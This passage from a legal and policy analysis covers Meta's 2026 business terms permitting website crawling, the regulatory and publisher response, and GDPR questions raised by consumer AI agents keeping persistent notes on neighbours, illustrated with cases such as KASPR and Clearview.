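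Site owners can reply that bots are already making the web less open. Read the Docs had to block AI crawlers to control its costs, and nobody can rely on a library catalogue that keeps crashing. Publishers are concerned about income as well as server load. Randi Øgrey, head of the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL), argued that media diversity is at stake "when the financial foundations of independent news media are weakened", according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026).

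Both arguments are sound, but they justify different measures. An overloaded server justifies a rate limit or a charge for heavy use, and both can apply regardless of who the visitor is. Lost advertising justifies asking for money from companies that replace the page with their own answer. Neither problem justifies refusing an unknown program that reads a few pages, as a default block does.

### Meta's Commercial Terms

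Øgrey was responding to new Commercial Terms that Meta planned to introduce on October 30, 2026. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, revealed their significance on October 15. Under the terms, business users would authorise Meta, or anyone acting for it, to use bots to "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" the websites associated with their products or services. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) quotes more of the clause, which also let Meta create test credentials and "periodically pull updates" from the sites. Another sentence let Meta use the content to develop, improve and train its products.

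The terms would have covered any business that managed a Facebook page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel, even if it never bought an advertisement (Kubicki, 2026, *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*). Businesses seemed to have no way to opt out short of deleting their accounts (Heer, 2026, *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*).

If the campsite had a Facebook page, it would therefore have agreed to let Meta's bots crawl its booking page repeatedly, despite the ban in its robots.txt. It would also have weakened any trespass or CFAA claim, because both depend on a lack of authorisation and the campsite would have given authorisation in writing. The person who accepted the terms might have been a summer employee who ran the Facebook page and had nothing to do with the website.

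The clause also covered websites "made available through your or users' use" of Meta's products. Read literally, that could include any page that someone links to. If the campsite shared a newspaper's review on Facebook, it would be claiming to give Meta permission to crawl the newspaper's site, which it has no right to give.

It is less clear whether the terms would have covered Muse. They referred to Meta and those acting on its behalf, while Meta describes Muse's browsing as the user's own activity. If Meta relied on the terms to defend Muse's visits, it would concede that Meta is the visitor. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, made a similar point about copyright. According to ABC News, she said Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required" to use creative works to develop its products.

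Meta said the terms didn't change how it used crawlers. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that their purpose was to get accurate product information for advertisements and recommendations on Meta's platforms, and that they were "not about scraping news sites". This is a plausible reason to crawl shops, because outdated prices in advertisements annoy customers, but it doesn't explain why the clause had to cover newspapers too. On October 16 Meta removed the word "train" and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products". Legal experts told Nieman Lab that the revised terms still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt (Heer, 2026, *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*).

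### Complaints, injunctions and a pause

The US publishers' association News/Media Alliance (2026) called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". *Publishers, advertisers ask EU and U.K. regulators to suspend Meta terms* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, asked the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to suspend them. Competition law suited the complaint because the problem was more that many businesses couldn't realistically refuse the terms than that they hadn't agreed to them. A business that left Facebook and Instagram to protect its website might lose much of its contact with customers.

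On October 23 Meta postponed the terms to November 20, saying it needed time to explain them. It also said owners could still use robots.txt to signal their preferences. *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the contract itself didn't mention robots.txt, so Meta was describing its current practice, which it could change. The Commission welcomed the delay, but *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites* (Southern, 2026) reported on October 26 that the permission to crawl remained the same.

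On October 28 a Norwegian court temporarily suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, and Meta promised not to change its policy without consulting the industry. Two days later the CMA opened an investigation and said it was concerned that Meta could use businesses' content, including for AI features, without giving them a choice (CMA, 2026). It has not yet decided whether Meta is dominant in a UK market, which it must establish first, or whether the terms abuse that position. A court in Brazil also issued a preliminary injunction. On November 5 Meta took down the proposed text and paused the changes indefinitely, according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026).

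Meta backed down three weeks after Nieman Lab's first report, far sooner than any of the scraping lawsuits produced a final result. The news industry had associations and lawyers ready to act, and because the same terms applied to every business user, campsites and hairdressers benefited from the publishers' campaign without joining it. Sites that object to an agent's visits can rarely benefit from others' efforts in this way, because each usually has to discover and prove the visits itself.

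The pause doesn't end Meta's contractual permission to crawl. Kubicki found no crawling clause in the Commercial Terms of March 2024, which remain in force, but Meta's separate advertising terms of August 2025 let it crawl advertisers' websites. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that this permission includes training. The campsite has consented if it bought an advertisement under those terms, but not if it only has a Facebook page.

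On November 18 Meta announced a three-phase consultation. It expects to show a revised draft to news organisations and regulators in early 2027 and has not set a new date for the terms to take effect, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026).

The European Publishers Council wants Meta to get separate, express authorisation for any use of a site beyond what a requested service needs, Rijo reports. The Norwegian publishers also want Meta to pay when it uses journalism in AI products, and to promise that publishers who refuse its terms won't be marginalised on its platforms. That promise would be the hardest to check, because Meta decides how many people see each post, and a newspaper whose audience shrank after it refused would struggle to prove why.

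## Personal data of people who appear on the pages

A site owner can agree to an agent's visits, in Meta's terms or anywhere else, but neither the owner nor the agent's user can consent for the people named on the site. In the EU and the UK, those people have their own rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in much the same form after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers information about any identifiable living person, even if anyone can read it online.

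Suppose a woman in an English village asks her agent to watch the local forum for anything that affects her street. The agent reads the forum every hour and keeps notes. After a few months, it has notes on Alan Price at number 12 and his wife Joan, who don't know the notes exist. The notes include that Alan is arguing with the council about a hedge, that the couple go to Spain every February, and that Joan has had a hip operation.

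### Whether the user or the operator is responsible

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes controllers as "the main decision makers" in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. Two parties that decide together are joint controllers.

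The user chose the forum and the reason for watching it. The operator gave the agent a memory and decided how long it lasts. If the operator also uses the notes to improve its products, it is a controller for that use. Responsibility for the note-taking itself is less clear. In Fashion ID (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By that reasoning, the user and the operator could well be joint controllers for the note-taking.

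This differs from the question in the Comet case, which depended on whose computer contacted Amazon. Moving the browser to the user's laptop would change little under the GDPR if the operator still received screenshots of the forum and designed the agent's memory.

### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, put up web pages about 18 people in her parish and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was on half-time medical leave. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover publishing such details to an unlimited number of people online.

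František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, lost the exemption without publishing anything. After attacks on his house, he installed a camera that also recorded the street and the entrance to the house opposite. The recordings helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the surveillance. The court decided in 2014 that filming a public space was not purely personal, although protecting his home could still be a lawful reason to film. In Fairhurst v Woodard, an English case from 2021, a woman sued her neighbour over his Ring security cameras rather than suing the company that made them, and a county court found that he had breached data protection law.

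The woman's notes are probably exempt while she keeps them to herself, because reading a forum and remembering what the neighbours wrote is ordinary behaviour. She would lose the exemption if the agent published a weekly digest about the Prices. She would probably also lose it if she were their landlord and used the notes to check on them, since that would serve her business. Ryneš creates some doubt even about private notes, because an agent that reads a public forum every hour is a little like a camera pointed at the street. But the camera in that case filmed everyone who passed, and the court might treat written notes differently.

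The exemption doesn't protect the operator. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. If the operator is a controller, it has to justify the notes and tell the Prices about them. If it is only a processor for an exempt user, it has to keep the notes secure, but nobody has to justify them or tell the Prices. This gives operators another reason to describe an agent as merely the user's instrument.

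That would be an odd result for a company that designed the memory. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, the ICO says members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent without help. It expects suppliers to keep many of those responsibilities and says it will be essential to identify at least one controller. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report isn't formal guidance, so an operator could still argue otherwise.

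### Lawful grounds without the neighbours' consent

A controller needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent must be specific and informed, so Alan's post about his hedge isn't consent for an AI company to store it. The user's contract with the operator doesn't provide a ground, because the Prices aren't parties to it. The most plausible ground is legitimate interests. To rely on it, the controller must have a legitimate reason, need the data for that reason, and check that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it.

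The user has a legitimate reason to want news about her street, but she doesn't need everything in the notes. The hedge dispute may affect her, but the Prices' holiday dates almost certainly don't. The ICO says organisations should not give agents information just because it might be useful later. That is hard to reconcile with a general-purpose memory, which is useful largely because nobody can predict what the user will ask.

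Recording Joan's operation needs an additional justification because the GDPR gives health data special protection. One exception covers information the person has "manifestly made public". Joan's own post on an open forum would probably qualify, but a friend's post wishing her a quick recovery wouldn't. The agent would have to record who wrote each post or, more simply, leave health out of its notes.

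### Telling people about the notes

A controller that gets personal data from someone other than the person it describes must normally tell that person within a month. If telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the controller can take other steps, such as publishing a notice. The ICO uses the term "invisible processing" for cases where people don't know that an organisation is using their data and so can't exercise their rights to see it, correct it or object to its use.

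A Polish case shows how much notifying people can matter. In 2019, Poland's regulator fined the data company Bisnode about €220,000 for emailing only some of the people whose details it had taken from public registers and relying on a website notice for millions of others. More than 12,000 of the roughly 90,000 people it emailed objected. A court later set aside the amount of the fine but upheld the duty to inform people who were still in business.

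Telling the Prices individually would also expose the user. If they received a message saying that an agent has notes about their holidays, they would wonder which neighbour's agent it was. A general statement on the operator's website would protect her, but it would tell the Prices almost nothing, and they would have no reason to look for it. Operators could avoid much of this problem by having agents leave names out of their notes unless the task requires them.

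### What persistence adds

If Joan posts that the house will be empty and deletes the post two days later, someone who reads the forum once a week has about a two in seven chance of seeing it. An agent that checks every hour will see it and may keep a note of it for years. Repeated reading also reveals patterns that no single post contains. The Prices may never have written that they go to Spain every February, but an agent can infer it from two or three years of posts.

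The agent might then add what they paid for their house, taken from a public register, and Alan's employer, taken from his LinkedIn profile. Each fact is easy to find, but together they could help a burglar work out when the house will be empty and what might be in it. The ICO warns that agents can quickly infer new personal information this way, which may count as profiling. It also notes that a mistake in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions. If the agent confuses Joan with another Joan Price who has unpaid debts, the user might refuse to lend her money without telling her why.

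The operator may also hold notes on the Prices from several of their neighbours' agents. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes concerns that Muse's memory could include details about its users' friends, family and contacts. The ICO lists the concentration of personal information in assistants as a new risk of agents. Keeping each user's notes separate would protect users from each other, but the operator would have to search many memories if Joan asked what it held about her.

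Persistence could also help the Prices. An agent that returns to the forum every hour can easily check whether a post is still there and could delete its note when the post disappears.

### KASPR's contact database

The closest decided case is probably KASPR, a French company that sold a Chrome extension for finding the contact details of people on LinkedIn. It had collected about 160 million contacts from LinkedIn and other sites. *Data scraping* (2024), published by the French data protection regulator CNIL, explains that people complained after KASPR's customers approached them. CNIL fined the company €240,000 in December 2024, or about 0.15 cents per contact.

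Some LinkedIn users had let only their connections and their connections' connections see their contact details, but KASPR collected the details anyway. CNIL found that letting contacts see the details did not authorise KASPR to take them. The Prices could make a similar argument if the forum admitted only members and the agent used the woman's login, since they had written for other villagers, not an AI company.

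CNIL also objected to how long KASPR kept data that it had collected lawfully. The company kept contact details for five years but restarted the period whenever someone's profile changed, usually because of a new job. An agent could make the same mistake if it restarted the retention period for its notes each time it reread the forum. KASPR also waited four years to tell people that it had their data, then did so only in English. When people asked where it had found their details, it told them only that the sources were public. An agent could give the Prices a better answer if it saved the URL of the source post with each note.

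The order issued with the fine had much more effect than the fine. KASPR faced a penalty of €10,000 for each day it was late in complying with the order. CNIL's *Closure of the order issued against KASPR* (2026) reports that the company deleted its database and stopped collecting data from LinkedIn.

### Clearview AI's face database

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from public websites and lets customers search them by face. Clearview's crawlers save additional information with each image, according to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch regulator said that earlier fines had not changed Clearview's behaviour and that it would investigate whether the company's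 directors were personally liable.

The UK case has lasted more than four years because Clearview disputes that UK law applies to it. The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal overturned both, but in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided that the ICO had jurisdiction because Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview broke the law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

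Clearview appealed again, arguing that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that having to delete the data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026). Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (2026) dates the hearing to the week of October 19, 2026. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Its decision could affect agents whose operators do no business in the UK. If an American user's agent watched the village forum from a server in Virginia, the Prices might have UK rights against its operator only if the agent's hourly reading counted as monitoring.

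A consumer agent differs from both companies' products. KASPR and Clearview chose whom to include and sold the results to many customers, so neither could claim the household exemption. The forum agent collects far less, for one person with an ordinary reason for wanting it. But she lives near the Prices and knows them, so their holiday dates could be more sensitive for her to have than a work phone number is for a salesperson to have.

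### What regulators have said

Twelve privacy authorities, including those of the UK, Canada and Australia, issued a joint statement on scraping in August 2023, and 16 signed a follow-up in October 2024. They said that privacy law generally still protects publicly accessible personal information. According to a summary of principles by the law firm Dentons, mass scraping can count as a data breach that companies must report, and social media companies have a role in protecting their users.

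The authorities also expect websites to protect people from unlawful scraping, for example by limiting requests and detecting bots. The volunteer who runs the forum may therefore owe the Prices some protection from agents she can't recognise.

The ICO has done the most detailed work on agents so far. On October 8, 2026, it published a 37-page call for evidence. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the document is not binding but will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson of the ICO as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

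Several of the ICO's questions apply to the forum notes. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO asked about audit trails that show whose data an agent used, and about what developers should tell companies that deploy agents so that those companies can determine who the controller is. The audit trail that Muse shows its user would help the Prices only if the operator could also use it to find and delete the notes about them.

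Meta launched Muse in the UK in November. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the regulator told Meta beforehand that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. This wording should cover people like the Prices. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, but the ICO has not said whether Muse complies with the law.

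### The American exemption for public information

If the village were in the United States, the Prices would have much less protection. Many state privacy laws exempt publicly available information. California's exemption includes information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. Alan's posts on an open forum would probably be exempt, although posts restricted to members might not be. These laws also mostly apply to businesses, so they wouldn't restrict the user herself.

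Illinois has stricter rules for biometric data such as face scans, and people have used them to sue Clearview over its use of public photographs. The company agreed to a settlement that would have given them a financial stake in the company instead of a fixed sum. A federal appeals court rejected the deal in July 2026, partly because of its "meager" benefits for people elsewhere in the country, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. The Illinois law wouldn't cover written notes about a hedge or a hip operation.

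### No decision yet on a consumer agent

No regulator or court appears to have decided a case about personal data that a consumer agent collected in the background. There has been little time for one, since Muse reached the UK only in November and the EU in early December, according to Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (2026). Complaints may also be rare. People found out about KASPR because its customers contacted them, but the woman's agent reports only to her, so the Prices may never learn they have grounds to complain.
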